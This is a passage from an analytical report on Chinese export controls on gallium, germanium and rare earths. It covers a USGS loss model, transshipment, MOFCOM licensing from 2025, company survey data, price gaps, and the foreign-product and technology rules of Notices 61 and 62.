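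The first clause, on military users, has stayed in force since December 2024. GvW's *China Export Control Update* (2025), a German law firm's briefing, illustrates the difference with two shipments. During the suspension, a German company may sell wafers of Chinese gallium to a civilian American chipmaker, subject to the usual licensing, but may not sell magnets containing Chinese terbium to an American defence contractor. An American firm that makes chips for both phones and radars would have to keep its Chinese gallium out of the radar orders. So the suspension helps most in civilian uses, where substitutes are easier to find.

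### The Geological Survey's model of a full ban

A month before Notice 46, the US Geological Survey estimated how much the American economy would lose if China exported no gallium or germanium to anyone for a year. The study, *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (2024), first estimates how much metal would be left and at what price, then which industries would have to produce less.

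The first part depends on two elasticities, which measure how strongly buyers and producers respond to price. For gallium the estimates are −0.53 for demand and 0.40 for supply, so a 10% price rise reduces purchases by about 5% and raises production by about 4%. If r is the new price divided by the old one, the market outside China balances when:

share of supply lost = r^0.40 − r^(−0.53)

For a complete halt in Chinese gallium exports, r is about 2.6. The formula then implies that the rest of the world loses roughly 86% of the gallium it uses, after companies have drawn on their inventories. Producers outside China replace 46 percentage points of that, and buyers go without the remaining 39.5. The effect on germanium is much smaller, with the price rising 26% and the quantity falling 5.5%, mainly because other countries produce more of it and hold larger inventories. Those inventories alone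 could cover a 58% cut in Chinese germanium exports.

The second part uses tables that record what each of 405 American industries buys from the others. The model calculates the pattern of output closest to the one before the cut that uses no more gallium than is available. It assumes that industries stop making the products that contain gallium first. If a tenth of an industry's output contains the metal, its gallium use reaches zero once its output has fallen by a tenth. Finally, the model subtracts the higher cost of the metal from the profits of the companies that buy it.

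| Exports halted for a year | Fall in US GDP | Low to high estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | $3.1 billion | $1.7 to $8.2 billion |
| Germanium | $0.4 billion | $0.01 to $1.1 billion |
| Both | $3.4 billion | $1.7 to $9.0 billion |

The gallium loss is about 23 times the roughly $135 million that American companies spent on imported gallium metal and gallium arsenide wafers in 2025. Higher prices explain only 6% of the loss, and almost all the rest comes from goods that factories cannot make. A manufacturer that lacks a few cents' worth of gallium for an amplifier loses the sale of the whole amplifier, and its customer may lose the sale of a circuit board or a car part. The manufacturer would willingly pay several times the normal price for that gallium, so price rises alone do little damage and smuggling is profitable. Chipmakers bear nearly half the total loss, and the rest is spread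 over the many industries that buy from them.

Even so, $3.1 billion was only about 0.013% of American GDP, though GDP is a poor measure of how much a missing radar component harms an air force.

Some of the assumptions probably make the estimate too high. For example, the model assumes that customers cannot switch from wireless equipment to fibre when one of them runs short. Other assumptions lower it. The model leaves out finished devices that foreign factories could no longer make and sell to Americans, and it assumes that producers outside China can expand quickly. Part of the spare gallium capacity it counts is in the three countries that stopped production in the 2010s, and USGS says it is unclear how soon that capacity could be available. So far it has not become available. Schnebele estimates that producers outside China made 9,000 kilograms in 2025, the same as in 2024, despite much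 higher prices.

Nobody has tested the model, because China has never stopped all exports for a year. The December 2024 ban covered only the United States, so the $3.4 billion is not an estimate of what that ban cost, and American industry coping with the ban does not show that the estimate was wrong.

### American supply under the ban

American imports of gallium metal more than doubled in 2025, from 11,000 to 25,000 kilograms, even though China banned sales to the United States until November. The average price was about 30% higher. Reported consumption rose slightly, to 19,000 kilograms. Imports of gallium arsenide wafers fell to about a quarter of their 2022 weight, but most of that fall came in 2023, and American companies made more wafers themselves from imported metal.

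Kumar and Kotasthane (2026), in *Lessons from China's Weaponisation of Critical Minerals*, conclude that the controls raised American costs but did not reduce American consumption of either metal. They attribute much of this resilience to diversification. China supplied over half of American gallium metal imports in the late 2010s but less than a fifth by 2021–24, as Canada, Japan and Germany replaced it.

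The conclusion holds for gallium consumption, but "diversification" overstates the change, because American buyers' new suppliers still depend heavily on China. Canada and Germany produce no primary gallium, and Japan produces about 3,000 kilograms a year. All producers outside China together made little more than a third as much gallium as the United States alone imported in 2025. The rest of the imports must have come from recycled scrap, old stocks or Chinese metal that another country had refined or resold.

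The conclusion is weaker for germanium. The Geological Survey has published no figure for American consumption since 2021, so Kumar and Kotasthane infer it from imports, recycling and stockpiles. They note that the value of imports rose by about a third in 2025, but the price had doubled. By weight, imports of germanium metal fell by two-thirds. Imports of germanium dioxide, mostly from Belgium and Canada, rose by 6,000 kilograms, which offset less than half of that drop. Some American manufacturers reported acute shortages of minerals, particularly germanium, in an April 2025 survey cited by S&P Global.

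The clearest evidence of rerouting concerns antimony. The United States imported 3,834 metric tons of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico between December 2024 and April 2025, more than in almost the previous three years combined, according to a Reuters investigation carried by The Sun Malaysia. Over the same months, Thailand and Mexico were among the three largest buyers of Chinese antimony, though neither had been in the top ten in 2023. Neither country mines much antimony, and each has only one smelter. Mexico's reopened only in April, so the antimony probably came from China. *How US buyers of critical minerals bypass China's export ban* (BNN Bloomberg, 2025) reports that Ram Ben Tzion, whose company Publican vets shipments, called the evidence of transshipment clear but said that trade data could not identify the companies involved.

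The same investigation found that American imports of gallium and germanium were on course to match or exceed their levels before the ban. Gallium imports did, but combined imports of germanium metal and dioxide ended the year about a quarter below their 2024 level.

A ban on exports to one country leaks because buyers and traders outside the exporting country gain from evading it. The American buyer gets its metal, the trader in a third country keeps part of the price difference, and the trader's government usually has no reason to enforce Chinese law. Beijing can punish the Chinese exporter, but the exporter may have sold in good faith to a customer in Bangkok. The origin of gallium and antimony is also easy to hide, because customs officers can't tell where a refined metal came from by inspecting it.

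An exporting country can reduce the leak by selling less to everyone, so that third countries have little to pass on. Chinese germanium exports to the whole world fell by almost 80% in two years, which may be why germanium became so much scarcer in America than gallium. In 2025 China cut supplies of several critical materials to almost all countries at once. Teer suggests that its leaders did this because a cut aimed at the United States alone would have let other countries tranship the materials to the American defence industry. But a wider cut also hurts countries that have no part in the dispute, and gives each of them a reason to pay for a refinery outside China.

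## What happened when China began licensing rare-earth exports in April 2025?

Exports of the controlled materials dropped within weeks, and some factories in Europe and the United States stopped production that summer. Magnet shipments later recovered and reached a record in the first half of 2026. But yttrium, dysprosium and terbium are now many times more expensive outside China than inside it. MOFCOM has kept the licence requirement and uses it to decide which foreign companies get material, how much they get and what they may do with it.

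### What the April rule covers

MOFCOM's *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (2025) appeared on 4 April, two days after President Trump announced his "reciprocal" tariffs. It took effect immediately, so unlike gallium buyers in 2023, rare-earth buyers had no time to stock up. The rule applies to exports to every country.

The licensing requirement covers seven of the 17 rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. For each, exporters need a licence to ship the metal, certain alloys, the oxide and other compounds, and sputtering targets, which are plates or tubes that factories use as source material for thin films.

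The rule also requires licences for all samarium-cobalt magnets and for neodymium magnets that contain terbium or dysprosium. Complete engines and vehicles need no licence, even when they contain controlled magnets.

The November 2025 truce left the April licensing rule in force (Huld, 2025, *How Will China's Rare Earth Export Controls Impact Industries and Businesses?*).

### The fall and recovery of exports in 2025

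China's total rare-earth exports understate the effect of licensing because they include the ten rare earths that need no licence. Even a collapse in exports of one of the other seven may hardly change the total, which was 4.8% higher in April 2025 than a year earlier, 5.7% lower in May and 60.3% higher in June, according to Huld. Magnet exports to the United States fell much further, to 46.4 tons in May 2025, according to MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026). By August they had recovered to about 590 tons.

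Large civilian manufacturers were the first to get supplies again. Teer (2025) noted in an early policy brief that MOFCOM had granted some licences by mid-May, including for Volkswagen. Arcesati and Junusova (2025), in *Beijing’s rare-earths export licensing system*, add that the Chinese magnet maker JL MAG received permits fairly quickly for shipments to Siemens and Bosch.

Exports of most controlled materials recovered only partly. Teer's 2026 study includes an analysis of Chinese customs data up to December 2025 on 15 products, including some covered by other notices, such as tungsten and graphite. Exports of 12 of the 15 were below their earlier level, and nine were down by more than 40%.

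These statistics don't track every controlled item separately. The April announcement lists the same customs code for samarium, gadolinium and lutetium metal, and gives no code for the controlled magnets. A record total for magnet exports therefore doesn't rule out a shortage of magnets containing dysprosium or terbium.

Chinese figures also don't match importers' figures. One expert Teer interviewed compared China's reported exports of gallium and germanium to Europe in 2025 with the imports recorded by Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, and found "irreconcilable differences". The comparison did not cover rare earths, but the figures for the 15 products come from the same Chinese customs authority, so small differences between them may not mean much.

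### Factory stoppages and the European Chamber's surveys

In June 2025, Europe's car-parts industry association said that production lines were shutting down and that it expected more shutdowns as stocks ran out, according to Arcesati and Gunter's *China’s multi-purpose export controls raise pressure on Europe to derisk*. American carmakers also drew down their stocks, and some manufacturers halted production over the summer.

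The most detailed figures come from the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China, which represents European companies operating there. Its surveys differ in whom they asked and what they measured:

- **September 2025:** MOFCOM had approved 19 of 141 licence applications, or 13%, as Table.Media's *Survey* (2025) reported. Members counted seven production stoppages in August and expected another 46 in September.
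- **October 2025:** In an unpublished survey that Teer cites, 34% of companies reported added delays of one to two months, and 40% reported more than two months.
- **November 2025:** The chamber surveyed its members between 6 and 24 November, and 131 companies responded, according to Fatiguso, in *China, export controls weigh on foreign companies*. Of these, 75 said that China's export controls had affected them or would do so. The other 56 answered no further questions.
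- **2026 annual survey:** 32% of respondents said that Chinese export controls had affected them or companies in their supply chain, as reported by Park, in *European Firms Find China Easier to Operate in, Says Survey*.

Teer attributes the figure of 19 approvals to the October survey, but Table.Media had already published it on 21 September.

The low approval rate seems to conflict with Chinese customs data, which showed magnet exports rising sharply from June. One explanation is that the 141 applications over-represented delayed cases. StratNews Global reported that the chamber had become involved in these applications, and a company whose licence arrives on time has little reason to ask for help. The companies that got licences early were also large buyers, so a few approvals could release a lot of material. Some of the recovery may also have been in magnets that never needed a licence.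 The 13% figure is therefore a poor estimate of MOFCOM's overall approval rate, but it shows that many companies were still waiting five months after the rule took effect.

Two of the November percentages are shares of the affected companies, not of everyone who responded. Daily Sabah reports that 68% of the 75 affected companies had factories outside China that relied on controlled Chinese inputs. That is about 51 companies, or 39% of all respondents. Teer reports that 60% of the chamber's members expected moderate or significant disruption, but that figure is also a share of the affected companies. The question covered all the controls China had announced, including the October measures, which Beijing suspended just as the survey began. Some of the expected disruption would therefore have come from rules that have not taken effect.

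Costs varied widely. Bloomberg's *Europeans Tally Huge Costs of China’s Controls on Critical Goods* (2025) reports that one respondent put its additional costs at more than €250 million, and another expected them to equal about 20% of its global revenue for 2025. These are the extreme cases and are a poor guide to a typical company's costs. However, Teer argues that companies tend to under-report disruption because they need future licences and do not want to alarm shareholders.

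### Delay

According to the chamber, 40% of companies said processing took longer than the nominal 45 working days, and 42% reported further delays at customs. Teer concludes that Beijing generally does not keep to the limit. Late decisions were common, but the 40% figure alone does not support so broad a claim.

Huld attributes the delays of spring 2025 to an administrative backlog, which is plausible for the first few months. Before April, exporting rare earths was mostly routine and required only a customs inspection certificate. A small licensing team then had to examine thousands of products and buyers, and Arcesati and Junusova report that MOFCOM later hired more staff. But a backlog cannot explain why the ministry refused defence companies or limited how much civilian companies could buy. It also doesn't explain the shortages in 2026 well, because officials had more than a year of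 practice by then.

MOFCOM (2025) told reporters in December that it had promptly approved all compliant applications for civilian use. Outsiders cannot easily check this claim because the ministry decides which applications are compliant.

The EU has set up an online tool where companies log pending applications and customs problems so that officials can raise urgent cases with Beijing. The tool doesn't capture the time applications spend with provincial authorities, because the *User guide new Monitoringtool* tells companies to enter only those that have reached MOFCOM's central level. Teer warns that by flagging its most urgent cases, Brussels may reveal which European companies are most strategic or vulnerable.

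### Information and military uses

The Chinese company Innuovo Technology stated in one licence application that its magnets were for European wind turbines and not for military use. Companies in Europe and North America have also reported being asked for production data, customer names, transaction histories and pictures of their facilities. According to Teer, Beijing sometimes wanted photographs or drawings of sensitive components such as drone motors.

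The buyer has a strong reason to send more than the rules require, because it does not know what the official needs and may lose weeks of production if its answer is incomplete. In the November survey, 20% of companies called MOFCOM's demands excessive, and 11% were concerned about disclosing sensitive intellectual property. These percentages cover only companies affected by the controls, so the 11% is at most eight firms.

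It is less clear how Beijing uses the information. Teer argues that it could help Chinese companies copy products and help the government find weak points in European defence supply chains. Arcesati and Junusova heard similar worries from companies. These fears are reasonable, but they are about possible misuse, not documented cases.

The evidence on military buyers is clearer. MOFCOM denied Chengdu Galaxy Magnets permits for exports the ministry considered military-related, and Teer describes refusals to European defence manufacturers as categorical. In May 2025, Teer also cited early evidence that Beijing was threatening component makers in other countries, such as Korean transformer producers, with penalties if they supplied the American military.

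### General licences and the cap on volumes

General licences remove much of the delay, and MOFCOM (2025) confirmed in December that it had approved several applications for them from Chinese exporters. Few customers benefit so far. Teer says the licences cover "dozens" of European companies, although Beijing had originally indicated that they would cover about 80% of European industries. The licences last one year, though the maximum is three.

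They also limit how much a customer can buy. Participants in a private roundtable in April 2026, which Teer cites, described two caps:

1. Annual exports to the customer may not exceed its average over the previous three years.
2. The customer may import no more than a quarter of that amount in any one quarter.

Suppose a European motor manufacturer imported 9,000 kilograms of magnets over the past three years, an average of 3,000 a year. It may then import 3,000 kilograms this year, with at most 750 in each quarter. If its needs have not changed, it can keep running, but it cannot build up a reserve. It also cannot import the whole year's supply in January if it fears that Beijing will tighten the controls in March.

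The cap is a bigger problem for a growing company. The four companies below each imported 9,000 kilograms over three years, so they have the same cap, but their needs for the coming year are very different.

| Trend in imports | Past three years (kg) | Needed this year (kg) | Allowed (kg) | Share of need covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling 10% a year | 3,320; 2,990; 2,690 | 2,420 | 3,000 | All |
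| Steady | 3,000; 3,000; 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | All |
| Growing 20% a year | 2,470; 2,970; 3,560 | 4,270 | 3,000 | 70% |
| Doubling every year | 1,290; 2,570; 5,140 | 10,290 | 3,000 | 29% |

A cap set at a company's average imports over the past three years limits it to roughly what it imported two years ago. This matters little to a carmaker with stable sales, but a drone or robot maker that doubles its output every year would get less than a third of the material it needs. A start-up has no past imports from which to calculate a cap.

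The loss would also carry over into later years if MOFCOM recalculated the cap each year from actual imports. The doubling company could buy about 3,570 kilograms in the second year, and its allowance would eventually settle near 3,640 kilograms, well below the 5,140 it imported before the cap applied.

One way around the licences is to manufacture in China and export the finished product. Teer calls this a "fish trap", and reports that American carmakers warned the White House in 2025 that they might have to move production there. But so far, survey evidence suggests that more companies are looking outside China. In November 2025, 32% of affected companies were looking for suppliers in other countries and 36% planned to help establish supply outside China, while 11% planned to produce more in China with existing capacity and 4% planned to invest in new capacity there. One reason for the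 reluctance to move production to China, according to Arcesati and Gunter, is that a company might then face new Chinese export restrictions, or tariffs in the countries where it sells. Companies' plans may change, though, because expanding a Chinese factory may prove much quicker than waiting for a new refinery.

### Shortages and prices in late 2026

China exported a record amount of magnets in the first half of 2026, but it sent fewer to the United States and restricted sales to Japan from January, according to *China's magnet exports hit record highs* (Hsiao, 2026). In August, exports to the United States were 512 tons, 13% less than a year earlier, and those to Germany fell 22%. The research firm Capital Economics said China seemed willing to test the limits of its truce with Washington by approving licences more slowly, MiningMX reports.

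Magnet exports to Japan fell 17% in August, to about 212 tons, after a 52% drop in July. Exports of rare-earth compounds to Japan fell 48%, according to China Economic Review's *Japan’s rare earth imports see continued decline as China’s trade limits continue* (2026).

The most severe shortage is of yttrium. Manufacturers use yttrium oxide in coatings that protect parts of chipmaking machines from plasma, and in heat-resistant coatings for turbine blades. China exported 887 tons of it to Japan in the first nine months of 2025 and 18 tons in the same months of 2026, according to *比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇* (Wang, 2026), an article from the Chinese news site Guancha. Japan bought more from South Korea, the United States and elsewhere, but its total imports fell by about 70%. The United States received about 60 tons from China in March 2026, nothing in May or June, and some again in July.

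Prices outside China have moved far away from those inside:

| Material | Price outside China, as a multiple of the Chinese price |
|---|---|
| Dysprosium | 4 in 2025, about 20 in November 2026 |
| Terbium | 4 in 2025, about 8 in November 2026 |
| Yttrium oxide | about 125 in November 2026 |
| Gallium, under licence since 2023 | about 12 in November 2026 |

The 2025 figures come from Teer and compare Europe with China, while the later ones come from Bloomberg, as relayed by Wang. In November 2026, a ton of yttrium oxide cost about $1.15 million in Europe and $9,144 in China. Such a quoted price may reflect very few sales, and the head of Aclara, a rare-earth company, believes that most of the yttrium on sale abroad left China before the controls. But importers have paid extreme prices too. Japan's average import price for yttrium oxide in September was 64 times that of a year earlier.

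China's overall trade figures again show little of this. Its rare-earth exports in January to October 2026 were 8.7% lower by weight than a year before, according to Prime's *Китай сократил экспорт редкоземельных металлов на 8,7%* (2026). October's exports were worth $82 million, 45% more than a year before, according to Global Times; that is less than the price of 75 tons of yttrium oxide in Europe.

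The Japanese company Mitsui Kinzoku planned to buy yttrium in China, process it in Fukuoka into coating material for chipmaking equipment, and sell some of that material to Chinese customers. It opened a sales office in Shenyang in April 2026. By August it had no yttrium to spare for exports to China, and Wang reports that it may close the office if the shortage continues. In February, two North American coating companies told Reuters that they had paused part of their production. One kept its remaining stock for engine makers and other large customers, and turned away small and foreign buyers.

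Larger manufacturers have so far coped better. The Japanese chipmaker Kioxia and the engine-parts supplier IHI said in the autumn that the shortage had not affected their production. They are several steps down the supply chain from the raw material, and big customers often hold stocks, so a shortage at a coating plant may take months to reach them.

A licence does not guarantee delivery either. Wang reports that some licensed Chinese suppliers still hesitate to ship yttrium because they fear a customer will pass it on to a restricted user.

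## How did China extend its rare-earth controls to goods made abroad?

MOFCOM's Notice 61, issued on 9 October 2025, would have required companies outside China to get a Chinese licence before exporting certain magnets and parts, even between two foreign countries, if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the product's value. This rule for foreign-made goods was due to start on 1 December 2025. China suspended it in November, before any company needed a licence under it, and the suspension now runs until 10 January 2027.

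### The six notices of 9 October

Notice 61 was one of six that MOFCOM issued that day, four of them jointly with the customs administration. Jia and colleagues (2025), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, list the contents and planned starting dates:

| Notice | What it covers | Planned start |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | Synthetic diamond powder and crystals, diamond saws and grinding wheels | 8 November 2025 |
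| 56 | Equipment, ores and chemicals for processing rare earths | 8 November 2025 |
| 57 | Holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium | 8 November 2025 |
| 58 | High-energy lithium batteries, cathode and graphite anode materials, and machines for making them | 8 November 2025 |
| 61 | Certain rare-earth goods outside China | 9 October for Chinese goods, 1 December for foreign-made ones |
| 62 | Rare-earth technology and help to foreign plants | 9 October 2025 |

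The April 2025 rule already covered seven medium and heavy rare earths, and Notice 57 would have added the other five. Notice 56 covers much of what a foreign company would need to build its own refinery. The Chinese text of Notice 56 (2025) lists specific items, including extraction tanks with a mixing chamber of 0.5 to 14.2 cubic metres and the standard solvents for separating one rare earth from another.

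On the same day, China put 14 foreign organisations on its unreliable entity list, a separate blacklist that bars companies from trading with China or investing there. Most work in defence, but TechInsights is a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to see who made them. TechInsights had found components from TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix in a Huawei AI processor, according to Geopolitechs.

MOFCOM's spokesperson gave two reasons for the rare-earth notices, according to the English text in SMM's *Ministry of Commerce* (2025): foreign companies had passed Chinese rare earths on to military users, and some had illegally obtained Chinese technology and used it to supply such users. The timing suggests retaliation as well. On 29 September, ten days before the notices, Washington extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export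 Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) quotes a MOFCOM statement of 11 October complaining that the United States had introduced a string of restrictions within 20 days of trade talks in Madrid. But six detailed notices probably took longer than ten days to write, so the American rule may have influenced their publication date more than China's decision to draft them.

### What Notice 61 covers

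Notice 61 has two product lists. The list of raw materials has 13 entries: the seven metals that came under licence in April, four alloys, and the oxides of dysprosium and terbium. The list of products includes samarium-cobalt magnets, neodymium magnets that contain dysprosium or terbium, parts that contain any of these magnets, and sputtering targets made from the seven metals. A foreign company would need a licence to export three kinds of goods:

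- **Foreign-made products with Chinese content.** These are goods on the product list in which Chinese raw materials from the other list make up at least 0.1% of the value.
- **Goods made abroad with Chinese technology.** This applies to both lists and has no minimum value.
- **Chinese goods resold abroad.** This also applies to both lists, with no minimum. A German trader who bought terbium from China would need MOFCOM's permission to sell it to a Dutch factory.

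The lists leave out many materials and products. Neodymium is not among the 13 raw materials, so a motor with plain neodymium magnets is outside the rule however much Chinese neodymium it contains. The list includes yttrium metal but not yttrium oxide, the coating material now so scarce outside China. Finished chips are not listed either, even if a factory uses up a Chinese yttrium target to make them, because a chip is neither a target nor a part with a magnet in it. Asia Business Daily's *A Closer Look at China's Ministry of Commerce Announcements* describes the rule as covering any manufactured product with 0.1% Chinese rare earths, which is much broader than the rule's text.

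Notice 61 requires no licence for exports to China. Its Chinese word for "foreign" covers everywhere outside mainland China, including Taiwan, so TSMC and its suppliers would count as foreign companies.

### The 0.1% threshold in numbers

For a foreign-made product, the calculation is:

share = value of the listed Chinese raw materials ÷ value of the product

The prices below are invented. Suppose a Japanese company makes a $10 magnet containing $0.60 of Chinese dysprosium, a $200 motor contains four of these magnets, and a machine contains six of these motors.

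| Product, made outside China | Value | Chinese dysprosium | Share | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet | $10 | $0.60 | 6% | Yes |
| Motor | $200 | $2.40 | 1.2% | Yes, as a part containing the magnets |
| Cheaper machine | $10,000 | $14.40 | 0.144% | Unclear |
| Dearer machine | $20,000 | $14.40 | 0.072% | Probably not, unless each motor counts separately |

The cheaper machine is above the threshold, but it may not be on the product list. The list's section on magnets ends with "parts, components, and modules" in CSET's translation of MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025). A complete machine sold to its final user is not obviously any of these. However, the model declaration attached to the notice states that anything a customer makes from a controlled part is itself controlled if Chinese rare earths exceed 0.1% of the value of "each independently usable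 item", which a machine certainly is. The list should carry more weight than a model form, but an exporter who relied on the list would be taking a risk.

The same phrase makes it unclear whether the rule covers the more expensive machine. The dysprosium is below the 0.1% threshold as a share of the whole machine's value, but it makes up 1.2% of the motor's value, which is over the threshold if the motor counts as independently usable. For chipmaking equipment, the difference is large. A $200 million machine would need to contain $200,000 worth of the listed Chinese materials to reach 0.1%, whereas a spare motor for it could reach the threshold with a few dollars' worth. Geopolitechs relays a report that ASML was preparing for disruption and lobbying the Dutch and American governments.

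MOFCOM also did not explain which price to use, and the method of calculation is unclear, according to a briefing for the Japanese trade agency JETRO. In November 2026, dysprosium cost about 20 times as much outside China as inside it. If the $0.60 is the foreign price, the same dysprosium costs about $0.03 in China. At the Chinese price, the magnet's share is 0.3%, so it still needs a licence, but the motor's share drops to 0.06%, so it no longer needs one.

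The rule would also have treated some foreign factories worse than Chinese ones. SMM's *China Issues FAQs Clarifying Control Scope of Rare Earth Dual-Use Items* (2025) reports that MOFCOM explained in April 2025 that motors and loudspeakers were outside the controls on exports from China. A Chinese factory could therefore ship a motor to the United States without a licence, while a German factory that built the same motor from Chinese dysprosium would have needed one. This would have given manufacturers another reason to move production to China.

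### Whom MOFCOM would refuse

Under Notice 61, MOFCOM would in principle refuse any application to export to a foreign military user. It would also refuse exports for military purposes, terrorism, or weapons of mass destruction.

The same presumption applies to companies on the entity control list or the watch list, and to subsidiaries in which they hold at least 50%. If a company on the watch list owned half of a robot maker in Thailand, the robot maker would normally be unable to get the magnets, though it could still apply for them if the stake were 49%. This is harsher than usual for companies on the watch list, which can buy Chinese dual-use items if their suppliers accept extra checks. The rule would also affect more companies now than in October 2025, because MOFCOM placed 80 Japanese organisations on the two lists in the first half of 2026. Jones Day says the 50% rule does not formally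 cover subsidiaries of companies on the unreliable entity list, but MOFCOM might still examine them strictly.

For chips and AI there is a separate clause. In CSET's translation, applications "will be approved on a case-by-case basis" if the goods are for:

- developing or making "14 nm or smaller logic chips", or memory chips with at least 256 layers;
- equipment, testing tools or materials for making those chips; or
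- "R&D of artificial intelligence (AI) with potential military uses".

The Chinese term translated as "will be approved", 审批, means that officials examine an application and decide whether to approve it. The 14 nm category covers all the leading AI processors, since a smaller number means a more advanced manufacturing process. The memory category can cover flash storage chips, which have hundreds of layers, but not the high-bandwidth memory beside an AI processor, which is a stack of a dozen or so chips. The machines in a factory that makes high-bandwidth memory might still fall under the clause if the factory also made advanced logic chips or flash.

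The JETRO briefing observes that it is also unclear how this review would differ from an ordinary one, because MOFCOM already considers the end user and end use of every application. The law firms also disagree about the clause's scope. Jones Day reads it as applying to the goods that Notice 61 controls, which is the natural reading. Squire Patton Boggs thinks it covers applications for every item under Chinese export control, which would include gallium and germanium.

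Foreign exporters don't need a licence for shipments for emergency medicine or disaster relief, but they must email MOFCOM within ten working days of the shipment. All other foreign exporters must apply through MOFCOM's online system or pay a company or agency in China to do it. The Chinese version of each application document is authoritative.

### The compliance declaration

Notice 61 relies on companies to tell one another what is controlled. Each seller must give the buyer a signed declaration stating the share of controlled Chinese rare earths in the product and warning that the buyer may need a licence to export the product or anything made from it. The buyer must then do the same for its own customers.

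With the invented prices above, the chain could look like this:

1. A Chinese refiner gets a licence to export dysprosium to Japan, and writes "100%" on the declaration.
2. The Japanese magnet maker gets a licence to export magnets to Malaysia, and writes "6%".
3. The Malaysian motor maker gets a licence to export motors to the United States, and writes "1.2%".

One motor would need three Chinese licences before an American company could put it in a machine, and a delay to any of them would hold up the others. This would be true even if neither the Malaysian company nor its American customer had ever dealt with a Chinese supplier.

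The rules are unclear on sales within one country. CISTEC, Japan's centre for information on export controls, concludes that a foreign manufacturer must pass on the declaration even when it sells domestically. Squire Patton Boggs considers it uncertain whether such a sale would also need a licence. CISTEC warned on the day of the announcement that tracing Chinese content through later stages of assembly would be a considerable burden. A motor maker, for example, usually knows who sold it a magnet but may not know where the dysprosium in it came from.

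### Are foreign rare earths covered if the technology is Chinese?

Suppose a company mines rare earths in Australia and separates them in Malaysia, using a process developed in China but no Chinese material. Whether it would need a Chinese licence to export its dysprosium oxide depends on one clause, and the English sources give three different versions of that clause.

MOFCOM's Chinese text (2025) covers listed items made abroad "using China-origin technologies" (使用原产于中国的稀土开采……相关技术) for rare-earth mining, separation, metal refining, magnet making or recycling. The CSET translation applies "originally produced in China" to the rare earths, not the technology. In that version, the goods must contain Chinese rare earths to be covered, but the technology can come from anywhere. Jones Day agrees with the Chinese text about the technology but mentions only magnets and sputtering targets, not metals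 and oxides.

| Product, from Australian ore | Chinese text | CSET translation | Jones Day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dysprosium oxide, separated in Malaysia by a Chinese process | Licence | No licence | No licence |
| Magnet with this dysprosium, made in Japan by a Chinese process | Licence | No licence | Licence |

CSET probably mistranslated the clause. The Chinese phrase is long, and a reader could attach the origin to the wrong noun, but Mayer Brown, Squire Patton Boggs, Geopolitechs, CISTEC and the JETRO briefing all read it as referring to Chinese technology. Article 49 of Order 792, the notice's legal basis, also has a category for foreign goods made with Chinese technology. If the clause required Chinese rare earths, it would add much less, since the 0.1% rule already covers most products that contain them. Jones Day's narrower version is also hard to reconcile with the Chinese text,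 because the clause refers to the whole annex, which includes metals and oxides.

This could make Notice 61 an obstacle to replacing Chinese supply. A refinery using Chinese technology could buy all its ore outside China and still need Beijing's permission for each export. The notice has no exemption for technology acquired before a certain date, so a process licensed from China decades ago might count. It is also unclear which technologies count. Geopolitechs links the clause to those controlled under Notice 62, while CISTEC thinks any related Chinese technology counts, listed or not.

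### Notice 62 and help to foreign plants

China's Notice 62 (2025) requires a licence to export technology for mining, separating, refining or recycling rare earths, or for making magnets from them. The requirement also covers know-how for assembling, repairing and upgrading production lines. Passing on the technology through patent licensing, investment, teaching, exhibitions, joint research, consulting or employment counts as exporting it. For example, a Chinese separation engineer who joined a refinery in Malaysia and used unpublished methods there would be exporting technology.

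Two further provisions go beyond technology:

- Anyone who exports an uncontrolled product or service from China must apply for a licence if they know that a foreign rare-earth plant will use it or that it will substantially help one. An ordinary industrial pump could qualify.
- Chinese citizens and organisations may not give "any substantive assistance and support", in Squire Patton Boggs' translation, to foreign rare-earth plants without permission.

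Banks, shippers and online platforms must not help with a violation, and must ask their customers about licences when a shipment might be controlled. Technology already in the public domain is exempt, as is basic research. But a Chinese scientist who published a controlled method without a licence could face a penalty.

The controls also cover sharing technology with foreigners working in China. If a magnet company in Ningbo wanted to show a controlled process to a foreign engineer on its staff, it would have to apply for a licence and submit the engineer's passport details, CV, past countries of long-term residence and any links to military institutions. If the engineer travelled to a third country while the licence was valid, the company would have to apply again.

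Notice 62 prohibits exporting the technologies without a licence, although Jia and colleagues describe it as putting them in a prohibited category. The ban comes from the technology catalogue and is not part of the October package. Since December 2023, the catalogue has barred exports of technology for separating rare earths, producing the metals and making the main kinds of strong magnet, as Geopolitechs explains. Suspending Notice 62 therefore did not free Chinese companies to sell their separation processes abroad, and mainly lifted the extra restrictions on repairs, ordinary supplies and personal help.

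### How Notice 61 compares with American rules

Geopolitechs matches each of the three categories in Notice 61 to a paragraph of the American export regulations. The two systems are similar, but some of their differences matter to manufacturers.

The American de minimis threshold is normally 25% of a product's value, or 10% for a few heavily sanctioned countries, although any American content can be enough to bring some chipmaking machines under the controls. China's 0.1% threshold is 1/250 of the usual American figure. The motor in the example, at 1.2%, would be far below the usual American threshold but twelve times the Chinese one.

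American rules also depend heavily on where the product is going. A foreign product with enough American content may still not need a licence to be shipped to Germany or Japan. Notice 61 would require one for every destination outside China, even for trade between close allies in products with no military use. Mayer Brown similarly notes that the Chinese controls cover many commercial goods regardless of their national security applications.

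The American foreign direct product rule reaches further than Notice 61 in one respect. It can cover goods from a factory whose main equipment is a product of American technology, even if the goods contain nothing American. This is how Washington can restrict chips made in Taiwan. Notice 61 covers goods made with Chinese technology but doesn't explicitly cover goods made on Chinese machines. If China added such a rule, it could claim control over magnets from many new plants abroad that had bought Chinese furnaces and presses.

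The chip clause also draws on American controls. Its threshold for logic chips is nearly identical to the American one, but its threshold for memory chips is twice the 128 layers set in the American controls of October 2022, so Geopolitechs is only partly right to call the technical thresholds nearly identical. The ban on Chinese citizens helping foreign rare-earth plants resembles the American restriction on US citizens and residents supporting advanced chip production in China.

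### Could China detect breaches?

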